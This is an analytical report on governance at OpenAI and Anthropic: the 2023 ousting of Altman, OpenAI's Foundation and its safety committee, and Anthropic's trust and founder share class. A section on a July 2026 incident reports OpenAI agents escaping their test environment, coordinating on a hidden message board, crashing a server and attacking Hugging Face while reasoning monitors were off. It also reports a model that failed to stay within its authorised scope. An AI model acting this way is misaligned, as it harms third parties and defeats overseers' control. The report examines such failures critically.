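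The sale was back on track soon after Altman returned, as Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. It closed in February 2024 at the same $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). The dismissal therefore only delayed the sale by a couple of months, but the staff could not have known that on 20 November.

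### Money, loyalty and fear

These figures show that employees had a strong financial motive to sign, but the letter doesn't show how many signed for that reason. Others may have signed because they admired Altman or thought the directors incompetent.

The resignations on Friday night are better evidence. The three researchers left before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, at a time when leaving could have cost them their place in the share sale. Their decision is hard to explain by money alone. But all three had close ties to Altman and Brockman and may not have been typical of the other 747.

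Evidence for the financial motive comes mostly from anonymous employees. *Business Insider* reported in December 2023 that long-serving staff with a lot of equity had called colleagues on the Sunday night to urge them to sign. One person it quoted did not think Altman was the best chief executive but was thinking of the millions of dollars at stake. Others said nobody really wanted to work at Microsoft. The threat to move there may have been partly a bluff, although Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match the pay of anyone who came.

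Toner thinks fear also played a part. In a May 2024 podcast interview, she said that employees had been given a false choice between Altman's immediate return with a board of his own choosing and the destruction of the company, and that people were scared to go against Altman because they had seen him retaliate. She was defending her own decision, but peer pressure on this scale is plausible. Once most of a company has signed a public letter, a missing name stands out, so the last few hundred signatures are weaker evidence of what people wanted than the first few hundred.

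Murati's behaviour shows that an employee could distrust Altman and still want him back. She had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, yet her name was first on the letter. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, found that the documents in the case mostly made her account of the weekend more confusing. Her position makes more sense if she wanted the directors to restrain Altman but did not expect them to dismiss him.

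### Silence and poor preparation

From Friday until the settlement, the board gave no example of Altman's alleged lack of candour. As a result, it lost the support of people who might have defended the decision. Murati asked for fuller reasons. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors either, and was left to suspect "jealousies". In their letter, the employees complained that the board had never provided written evidence for its allegations.

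The directors had written evidence in Sutskever's 52-page memo, but they had trouble using it because so much of it came from Murati. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that the directors felt they could not reveal her role, even as she led the revolt against them. They had expected her to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent chief executive. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, concludes that the board failed to persuade either executives or employees that Altman had to go.

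Nobody knows whether publishing the evidence would have saved the decision. A few documented falsehoods about safety reviews might have split the staff, particularly the safety researchers. But the memo also contained second-hand stories that Sutskever had not checked, and Altman's supporters would have found them quickly. The directors could have made a strong public case only if they had tested the evidence before the vote.

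The board's lack of preparation is easier to establish. Hagey wrote that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer. He testified that he had not expected them to cheer, but had "not expected them to feel strongly either way". He misjudged them badly, despite having worked beside them for eight years. This misjudgement explains why the board had no plan for keeping the staff, no message for investors and no agreement with Microsoft.

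Toner gave a partial explanation in the same interview. She said Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine the board if he had learned of its plans, so the directors told almost no one apart from their lawyers. The risk was real, since they would have lost their majority if any one of the four had changed sides. But they could have prepared a detailed statement and a list of calls to make on Friday afternoon without telling anyone outside the group. The need to keep the vote secret also does not explain why they stayed silent for three days afterwards.

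### Microsoft's part

The timing suggests that Microsoft's offer mattered a great deal. The directors held out against investors and executives all weekend and were still confident enough on Sunday night to appoint Shear. They gave way within two days of Nadella's announcement. However, the employees' letter appeared on the same day as the announcement, so the timing cannot separate their effects. The letter also relied on the offer, because a threat to resign is far more convincing when 770 jobs are available at Microsoft.

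There is less evidence that Microsoft organised the revolt. Murati testified that employees, not Microsoft, had organised the petition, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Trial*, a digest of press coverage. Fortune claimed in 2023, without naming a source, that one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft the petition. Both may be right, since Murati was asked about Microsoft, not the other investors.

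Nadella gave the court a simpler motive. He feared that OpenAI's people would leave en masse, and he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting their own company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. Other companies were already recruiting. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, as one of the keenest. But Microsoft was the only bidder that already ran OpenAI's models in its own data centres, so only its offer would have let the group carry on together.

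South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that Microsoft also signaled it would not oppose Altman's return to OpenAI. Microsoft stood to gain a research laboratory if he stayed away and a grateful partner if he went back. It therefore did not need to plot against the directors, who were the only party that would lose either way.

*OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion article in Scientific American, blamed "raw money power" for the collapse of the nonprofit's control. This is right about the pressure on the board but too simple about the result. Money made the independent directors' position untenable, but it did not buy their votes. They held no equity in OpenAI, and after nearly the whole staff had turned on them, they bargained for another day and used their remaining leverage to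 get concessions.

### What the departing directors obtained

D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, stayed on the board even though the employees had demanded that every director resign. He therefore helped choose the next board and could tell its members what had happened. He was still a director after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. His seat was the directors' most lasting gain, though his one vote could no longer block a decision.

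Keeping Altman off the board achieved much less. The new directors gave him his seat back on 8 March 2024, after about three and a half months. The settlement had excluded him only from what OpenAI called the "initial board" and left later directors free to reinstate him. Brockman has remained an executive and was not on the board that OpenAI named after the restructuring.

The departing directors had secured the promise of an investigation, which became the WilmerHale review. They had no right to see or publish its report, and no say over who would act on it. The new board used the review to justify its confidence in Altman.

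Altman's side gained influence over the new board too. The jury in 2026 saw text messages in which Nadella and Altman discussed possible directors. Taylor, the new chair, was one of the two people the employees had suggested in their letter. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining its ties to OpenAI. Altman therefore had a say in choosing the directors who would oversee him, which he had not been able to insist on while Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held a majority. This does not prove that the new directors lacked independence.

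### The contrast with Uber

Travis Kalanick, the founder and chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, lost his job in June 2017 and did not get it back. Five large investors, led by Benchmark, a venture capital firm with a seat on Uber's board, sent him a letter demanding that he resign at once. *The New York Times* reported that the five held about 40 per cent of the votes, which was not enough to force him out by themselves. He resigned after a day of argument.

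Kalanick lost his job for good even though he had much more formal protection than Altman. He had a large block of votes and the right to fill several board seats, and he filled two of them that September without consulting his fellow directors. He stayed on the board until the end of 2019. Altman had no such protection, yet he was back in his job within five days.

Uber's investors wanted Kalanick out because they thought he was endangering their money after months of scandal over sexual harassment, a trade-secrets lawsuit and a tool for evading regulators. They could also refuse to support him in the next round of funding. OpenAI's investors wanted Altman back because they thought his dismissal endangered their money. At both companies, employees with shares had similar interests to the investors.

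More than 1,000 Uber employees signed a petition for Kalanick's return, but they were fewer than one in ten of the company's more than 12,000 staff. No rival offered to hire them all, and Uber's drivers and passengers would have kept using the app if some of its engineers had left. Employees had also had months to learn about the accusations against Kalanick before he resigned. Susan Fowler, a former engineer, had published her account of harassment in February, and a week before he resigned, Uber released the recommendations of an inquiry led by Eric Holder, a former US attorney general.

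Uber had no successor ready either, and a committee of executives ran the company for about two months until Dara Khosrowshahi took over. So the lack of a replacement cannot by itself explain why OpenAI's directors failed. A company can manage without a chief executive for a while if its staff and investors accept that the old one has gone. OpenAI's staff and investors kept asking for Altman even after the board appointed Murati and then Shear.

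The comparison is imperfect, because Uber's investors were protecting their own money and OpenAI's directors were supposed to be protecting the public. This difference makes the OpenAI case more worrying for anyone who relies on a safety mandate. Investors will often help remove a chief executive whose conduct threatens the value of their shares, but they have much less reason to help when his conduct makes the company more valuable and puts other people at risk.

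## What can OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee do now, and have they done it?

In December 2024, a year after Altman's return, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation outside the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would be left with charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. Under the version that took effect on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a model's release.

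The safety committee's chair has testified that the committee formally asked for two delays. The committee's role in the largest safety decisions of 2026 is much harder to establish because OpenAI has published little about how it works.

### Control through the Class N shares

Since the restructuring, OpenAI Group has had its own board, which the Foundation controls through a special class of stock. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these Class N shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the power to remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the shares.

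OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or its material assets, or to issue more Class N shares. It needs the same approval to create shares that vote on directors, with an exception for one existing class of stock. These approvals keep the company from bypassing the Foundation, for example by merging into a corporation that has no Class N shares.

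OpenAI Group's charter allows directors to be removed by the Foundation or by a two-thirds vote of the shareholders, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, warns that investors could use this vote against directors who take the mission too seriously.

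For now, investors seem unlikely to remove directors against the Foundation's wishes. The Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares after the restructuring. If each share carries one vote, investors would need about nine-tenths of the other shares to reach the two-thirds required for a removal the Foundation opposed. The Foundation would still choose the replacements. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake, investors would need a smaller proportion of the other shares.

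OpenAI Group's board can dismiss Altman because he is that company's chief executive. The Foundation's board could remove him only indirectly, by replacing company directors who refused to act. Nearly the same people would decide at both levels. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on OpenAI Group's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the company.

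If each board decides by simple majority, five of those nine could dismiss Altman directly. The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board would need four of the nine to join them to replace the company's directors. The separate Foundation board therefore reduces the number of the nine needed to remove Altman from five to four.

### The mission-only rule and the committee

OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and this rule also covers everything the SSC's members do as committee members.

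*OpenAI Report Card* criticizes OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. The change probably makes little difference to the rule, which names safety and security and takes the mission from the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. A more serious limit is that the rule binds only directors, who make few safety decisions themselves. When an engineer or manager decides whether to stop a risky test, the rule affects that decision only if the board or the committee reviews it or has told managers to apply the same priority.

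OpenAI announced the SSC in May 2024, before the restructuring and after disbanding its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling very capable AI. The SSC became an independent board committee that September. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* lists its four members at the time: Zico Kolter, the chair and a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon; Adam D'Angelo, from the old board; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. They could already delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

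The attorneys general required OpenAI to keep the safety committee inside the nonprofit and to put in writing the committee's strongest power, which is to halt a release. The committee can use this power even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so it does not have to show that the company broke its own rules.

The chair cannot serve as a director of OpenAI Group but may attend all meetings of its board and board committees. He also receives the information its directors regularly get, along with anything more they are given about safety and security. This access is broad, but it is of little use when the directors themselves have not been given the information.

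The California Attorney General also obtained a promise that OpenAI Group will provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff, research and access to models that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

### How a release reaches the committee

OpenAI has described the early steps of a release decision in some detail but has said very little about the last one. Staff begin by testing the model. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, in a closed test environment; internal deployment, when employees use it for their work; and external deployment to customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

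The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, then uses the results to judge whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It does this under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on when a model is safe to release. The group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

For major releases, OpenAI's leaders also brief the SSC on the safety evaluations. The committee can ask for more data before its final review, require further safeguards or halt the release.

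It is unclear whether OpenAI needs the consent of its Safety and Security Committee before a release or may go ahead unless the committee objects. The California Attorney General's memorandum provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. The word "effective" fits either arrangement, and OpenAI has not published the contract. If consent is required, the committee can hold up a release by doing nothing. Otherwise, a few part-time directors have to spot the danger and act before the launch date.

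OpenAI has not defined "safety and security" either. The committee oversees practices in "model development and deployment", which suggests that its authority extends to training and internal tests, but its power to halt is explicit only for releases. A board resolution of 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's authority in full, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish it. The company's November post says only that safety determinations "may be" reviewed with the staff panel and overseen by the committee, and does not list any that must be.

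The written standards are also out of date. According to a September report by lawyers from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI (Not For Private Gain, 2026), OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025. The framework therefore mentioned neither the separate company nor the SSC's power to halt a release. Under the framework, OpenAI would write safeguards for the highest risk level, "critical", only when a model was about to reach it. OpenAI then classed its model Astra as critical for cyber-attacks before it had written those safeguards.

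OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework. Without a written standard, the SSC could still halt Astra, but its members would have less to measure the staff's proposals against and would depend more on the staff's view of what was enough.

### Two formal delays

Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 is the only detailed evidence of the committee's work. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said. He added that the committee had asked for information before its final review many other times, which had ended up delaying the model. He reported no pushback from the company.

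Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever management sends it. He was under oath and had first-hand knowledge, though he was describing his own committee and OpenAI had an interest in showing the court that its nonprofit still had real power.

It is much weaker evidence of what would happen in a serious dispute. Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know when or why the committee used its authority. A week's wait for a missing test result does OpenAI little harm, but a three-month delay to a flagship model might lose it the lead over a competitor. The absence of pushback could mean that Altman accepts the committee's authority, or that its members have never asked for anything he strongly objected to. The SSC is not publicly known to have blocked a release that Altman was determined to make.

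The informal delays may be the more useful part of the record. A committee can slow a release without a confrontation by asking questions until it is satisfied, and managers who expect the questions may do more testing beforehand. But outsiders cannot measure this influence, and management could satisfy a less expert committee with a longer report.

### Who stopped training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

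OpenAI held back its models several times in the second half of 2026. On 18 August it said it was slowing training because of the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. In September it paused training again after another incident. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model planned for October, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

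OpenAI has not publicly attributed any of these decisions to the SSC. In its November post, OpenAI says that "we" pause training or hold back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". It mentions the committee only in the general remark about what the committee may oversee.

Management probably made the decisions, and the committee may have reviewed them. If an independent committee had ordered a halt, a company facing investigations into its safety practices would have had good reason to say so. But this is an inference from the company's silence. The unpublished contract may have required the committee's consent, or its members may have pressed for the pauses in private.

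The difference matters because a check on a chief executive is needed most when he wants to go ahead. If Altman and his managers chose to pause, the SSC's power over them remained untested. Managers may be quicker to stop when they know directors can overrule them, but outsiders can't distinguish a pause made for that reason from one management would have made anyway.

### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

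In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is supposed to oversee the practices that failed, so the incident is the hardest challenge it is known to have faced since the restructuring.

The warnings had started two months earlier, according to the chronology in Not For Private Gain's report. From 12 May the agents were using an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. A team at the company noticed that month but did not understand the significance. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it, then resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

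The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. Reuters reported that OpenAI had taken a week to notice.

As far as the public record shows, staff below board level made the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. OpenAI has not made clear whether Altman or any director knew of them, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes. The committee's only confirmed role came afterwards, when OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

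The committee could not have stopped the attack once it was under way, because OpenAI's managers did not know about it. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is a better measure of oversight, because by then staff knew about the suspicious activity and the crashed server, and there was time to ask the committee. The company's reporting failed if nobody asked the committee, and the committee's judgement failed if it knew and let the tests continue.

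The committee's authority over those tests is also in doubt. OpenAI was not about to release the models involved, so the committee's clearest power did not apply. Whether OpenAI needed its approval to keep testing unreleased models depends on a contract that has not been published. This gap is serious if a capable model is most dangerous before release, when its developer runs it without the safeguards in customers' versions.

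Not For Private Gain lists the mission-only rule as "potentially noncompliant" because of the incident. The evidence for that is weak, because a bad decision about a test does not prove that anyone put profit first, and the people known to have made it were not directors. The evidence of poor monitoring is much stronger. OpenAI admitted that its systems for monitoring models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

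California sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the incident in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and speed before safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims yet. The complaint's introduction refers to both defendants as "OpenAI" and doesn't separate the Foundation's failures from the company's. If the figure of 80 is right, it matters how many of those incidents reached the SSC.

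An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Even OpenAI's critics accept part of this, since models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained access to other organisations' systems. But OpenAI, unlike the other laboratories, had kept its public benefit corporation under a charity's control by promising two states that a safety committee would oversee such work.

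### Nine directors with two jobs

Critics' main structural complaint is that the two boards overlap. Nine people sit on the boards of both the charity and the company, which must weigh its stockholders' interests on most matters. If the company's board neglected the mission, those nine would have to decide whether to remove themselves or their colleagues.

To manage the conflict, the memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take a yearly course on the duties they owe to each organization, taught by OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Even if the course explains which duty applies, it cannot make a director judge his own performance impartially. The compliance officer also works for the company that the Foundation is supposed to control.

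One advantage of this arrangement is that directors who attend both boards' meetings know far more about the business than directors of a separate charity would. Poor information was one of the old board's main complaints. On safety issues, the two roles also carry the same duty on paper. The conflict can still return when directors have to consider delaying a launch they have spent months working on.

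Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation's job narrowly at the *Musk v. Altman* trial. Asked whether the Foundation had staff working on safety research, he said the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the Foundation as an overseer. That may infer too much from an answer about research staff, but Taylor left out the Foundation's most important power over the company.

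### A committee without known staff

The SSC's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees, and critics found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money. That month it also pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year and announced a search for an executive director to oversee them, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). By September the Foundation had no chief executive.

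OpenAI may be lending staff to the committee under its agreement to support the Foundation, but that agreement is not public. Borrowed employees would help with technical questions, but they would be checking the work of managers who decide their pay and promotion. The committee needs at least a few people who answer only to it.

The Foundation can afford staff for the SSC. Its assets reached $167 billion by December, making it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which relays a report in *The New York Times*. Its board also makes the final decision on what resources the company must provide. If the SSC lacks staff, the Foundation's directors are therefore mainly responsible, and Altman could not easily prevent them from fixing this.

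### The directors' business ties

David Vélez, who runs the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY Mellon, joined both of OpenAI's boards in July 2026. Vince was to chair the audit committee as the company prepared for a possible stock-market listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. Both banks are customers that OpenAI profiles on its website. Taylor runs Sierra, another business partner of OpenAI.

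The ties to Cerebras, a chipmaker, are more troubling. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the company about two months after the restructuring, and Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all own shares in it, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. In May a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI wrote to California's attorney general that such holdings were "evidence of self-dealing", ArcaMax reported. Owning the shares does not prove that anyone voted for the contract to enrich himself.

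Vélez and Vince have only a modest reason to protect OpenAI, because a bank that buys its products could switch to a competitor. A Cerebras shareholder stands to gain when OpenAI buys more computing power and could lose if a safety decision slowed OpenAI's training. This matters particularly for D'Angelo, who was on the SSC when it became independent in 2024. Yet he is the only current director who has voted to dismiss Altman, so a director's investments are a poor guide to whether they will resist the chief executive.

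OpenAI Group's board decides which of its own members are independent. Altman is the only director from management, so the board easily meets a narrow definition of independence. Not For Private Gain argues that most of the directors have business links that could affect their judgement when the mission and profit conflict, and has asked OpenAI to publish the standard it uses.

The Foundation has a financial reason to favour growth. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant, a right to receive more stock if OpenAI Group's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so it would have to reach $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC toward speed. The mission-only rule forbids the committee's members from considering the financial interests of stockholders,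 including the Foundation. But the Foundation's gains would pay for charitable work, so a director could come to see a profitable release as good for the mission.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

The restructuring agreements gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to have a second director who, like the SSC's chair, was not on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. He also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. Christiano led research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government on testing frontier models.

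Christiano's public views make him an unlikely choice for a company that wanted a quiet committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, but stressed that these were rough personal beliefs. He also wrote that developers should slow down where necessary, and that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices.

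*OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suspects it was a publicity move, because it came less than two months after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The timing supports some suspicion, but OpenAI's motives matter less than what Christiano can do once he is there. He can recognise a weak safety test without relying on the company's explanation, which few directors of any company could do. Approving something reckless would also damage his professional reputation outside OpenAI.

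He still has only one of 11 votes on the Foundation's board, and his expertise cannot help if the committee never learns of an incident. He has kept his government post, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. In his statement he asked the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot currently judge his own committee that way, because they do not know which releases it delayed or whether anyone warned it about the escaped agents.

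### The missing report and a possible listing

OpenAI Group promised to report publicly at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. It had published no such report by early September, and the first anniversary of the restructuring fell on 28 October. If one has appeared since, it has attracted little notice. Not For Private Gain wants the first report to explain what counts as a safety and security decision, how the SSC has used its powers, what staff it has and how it learned of the incidents before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could answer most of these questions in a few pages without revealing technical secrets.

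In November OpenAI agreed to give four independent evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, what it called "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI expects the evaluators to publish reports. The SSC could use these reports to check what OpenAI's staff tell it, though they will cover the company's models and safeguards more than the committee's own conduct.

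A stock-market listing would bring in new shareholders with no commitment to OpenAI's mission. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the company had filed confidentially to go public. According to the Economic Security Project, critics have asked California's attorney general to examine whether the Foundation's governance is independent enough before any listing goes ahead.

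On paper, the Foundation's power to appoint directors is protected, because the company cannot weaken the Class N shares without the Foundation's approval, and California must get 21 days' notice before the Foundation gives it. The SSC's approval right is easier to change because it rests on a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The memorandum requires OpenAI to tell the attorney general about material changes to that contract, but the same nine people form a majority of both boards that would agree to them.

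## How far can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust constrain its founders?

An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), oversees Anthropic by electing a majority of its board. None of the trustees is also a director, whereas at OpenAI nine people sit on the boards of both the charity and the company. But when Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, it gave its seven founders just over half of the votes on nearly everything else that stockholders decide.

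On paper, the trust can assemble a board that would dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Whether it could do so against the founders' wishes depends on one of the board's seven seats, over which the founders reportedly have a veto. It also depends on the company's employees, whose votes may allow the founders to overrule the trust.

### A stockholder with no money at stake

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to serve an aim, whereas an ordinary trust holds property for particular people. The LTBT's aim is the public benefit named in Anthropic's charter, and the trustees must use their powers to make the company balance that benefit with the other interests a public benefit corporation has to weigh.

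The trust holds Class T stock, now a single share, which lets it elect and remove directors. The share pays the trustees nothing and they cannot sell it, so their wealth does not depend on whether Anthropic releases a profitable model or holds it back.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by three lawyers who helped design the trust (Morley, Berger and Simmerman), describes how trustees are chosen. Anthropic picked the first five, and trustees choose their own successors, who serve one-year terms. The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about each appointment but do not need anyone's consent, so Amodei can argue against a candidate but cannot block the appointment.

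Trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse a request that would, for example, expose confidential customer information or involve a clearly unreasonable expense. These exceptions are narrow, but the trustees have to know what to ask for, and the right to request information does not ensure that they hear about an engineer's worry about a model.

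The trust must also receive advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Notice gives the trustees time to object or to replace directors before the board votes, but it does not let them veto the action. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it wanted the trustees to focus mainly on extreme events and long-range questions, and did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

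NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They can only elect directors who are willing to do it. OpenAI's safety committee can order a halt to a release, but Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors to halt one or replace them, which could take longer than the time left before a launch.

### Three years to reach a majority

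Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and planned for it to elect its first director in 2023. Under the redesigned version, the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It argued that a young business works best with simple governance, and that a gradual start would let it correct mistakes in an untested design.

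The trust was slow to use its power. It appointed Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, a machine-written summary of Anthropic's pre-listing charter, dates the last phase of the trust's powers to November 2024. If that is right, the trustees could have elected a majority of the board about 17 months before they did.

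The appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, gave trust-appointed directors a majority on Anthropic's board in April 2026, according to the company. The four trust appointees were Kreps, Hastings, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

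A careful search may explain some of the delay. Still, for most of the time that Anthropic was growing from a small laboratory into one of the world's most valuable companies, the founders and an investor had at least as many directors as the trust. Judging the trust by the company's decisions before April 2026 therefore mostly means judging a board that the trustees had not yet filled.

### Five classes of stock

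Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before its listing, divides the stock into five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
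| F | A company owned by the founders | 50.1 per cent of the total on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

Class F is a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes stockholders can cast on a general matter. If Anthropic sells more Class A shares, the Class F share gains enough votes to keep that percentage. Buying every Class A share on the market would therefore not give an investor a majority.

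The share belongs to Founder LLC, whose first members are the seven founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use it, however much stock they own. Four of the seven can normally direct it, although some decisions need more, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. The Amodeis therefore need the support of at least two other founders to direct the share. If no majority agrees, its votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

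The number of founders needed for a majority falls as founders leave. The arrangement continues as long as three eligible founders remain, and two of three is a majority, so the siblings could one day direct the share by themselves. Once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes back the share without payment after another 450 days. The founders' control can therefore last about a year and a half after their number drops below three. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

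Class F separates the founders' votes from their wealth almost completely. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists founder holdings for 30 September that total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2 per cent of the company. Lichtenberg (2026) found in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder can give away 98 per cent and still keep a say over Class F. If only three founders remained and each had given away that much, they would direct more than half of the company's general votes while holding less than a thousandth of its stock.

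Anthropic argues that without founder control, investors might push it to put money ahead of its mission. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, it described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests. The pledges strengthen the argument, because founders who gave away most of their shares under an ordinary structure would also lose most of their influence, and might keep the shares for that reason.

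The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objected that public shareholders will have no voice and must trust seven people to do the right thing for humanity. This is nearly right, since the Class A votes decide a general matter only if the founders cannot agree among themselves. But weak shareholders are not obviously a loss for people outside the company, because shareholders would often ask for a faster release.

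The greater problem is that Class F offers no protection if the founders want to do something dangerous. They may believe that Anthropic must stay at the frontier to make AI safe, and this belief could lead them to the same decision as a desire for profit would. Only the trust can elect directors without their votes, so its power over the board matters more than it did when investors could also outvote the founders.

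### The seventh seat

Class T directors are supposed to make up a majority of the authorised board, so the founders cannot outnumber them just by adding seats. On a board of seven, that means four Class T directors. But La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reported on 16 November that the trust elects only three directors outright. Other stockholders elect three more, and the founders decide those elections with their 50.1 per cent.

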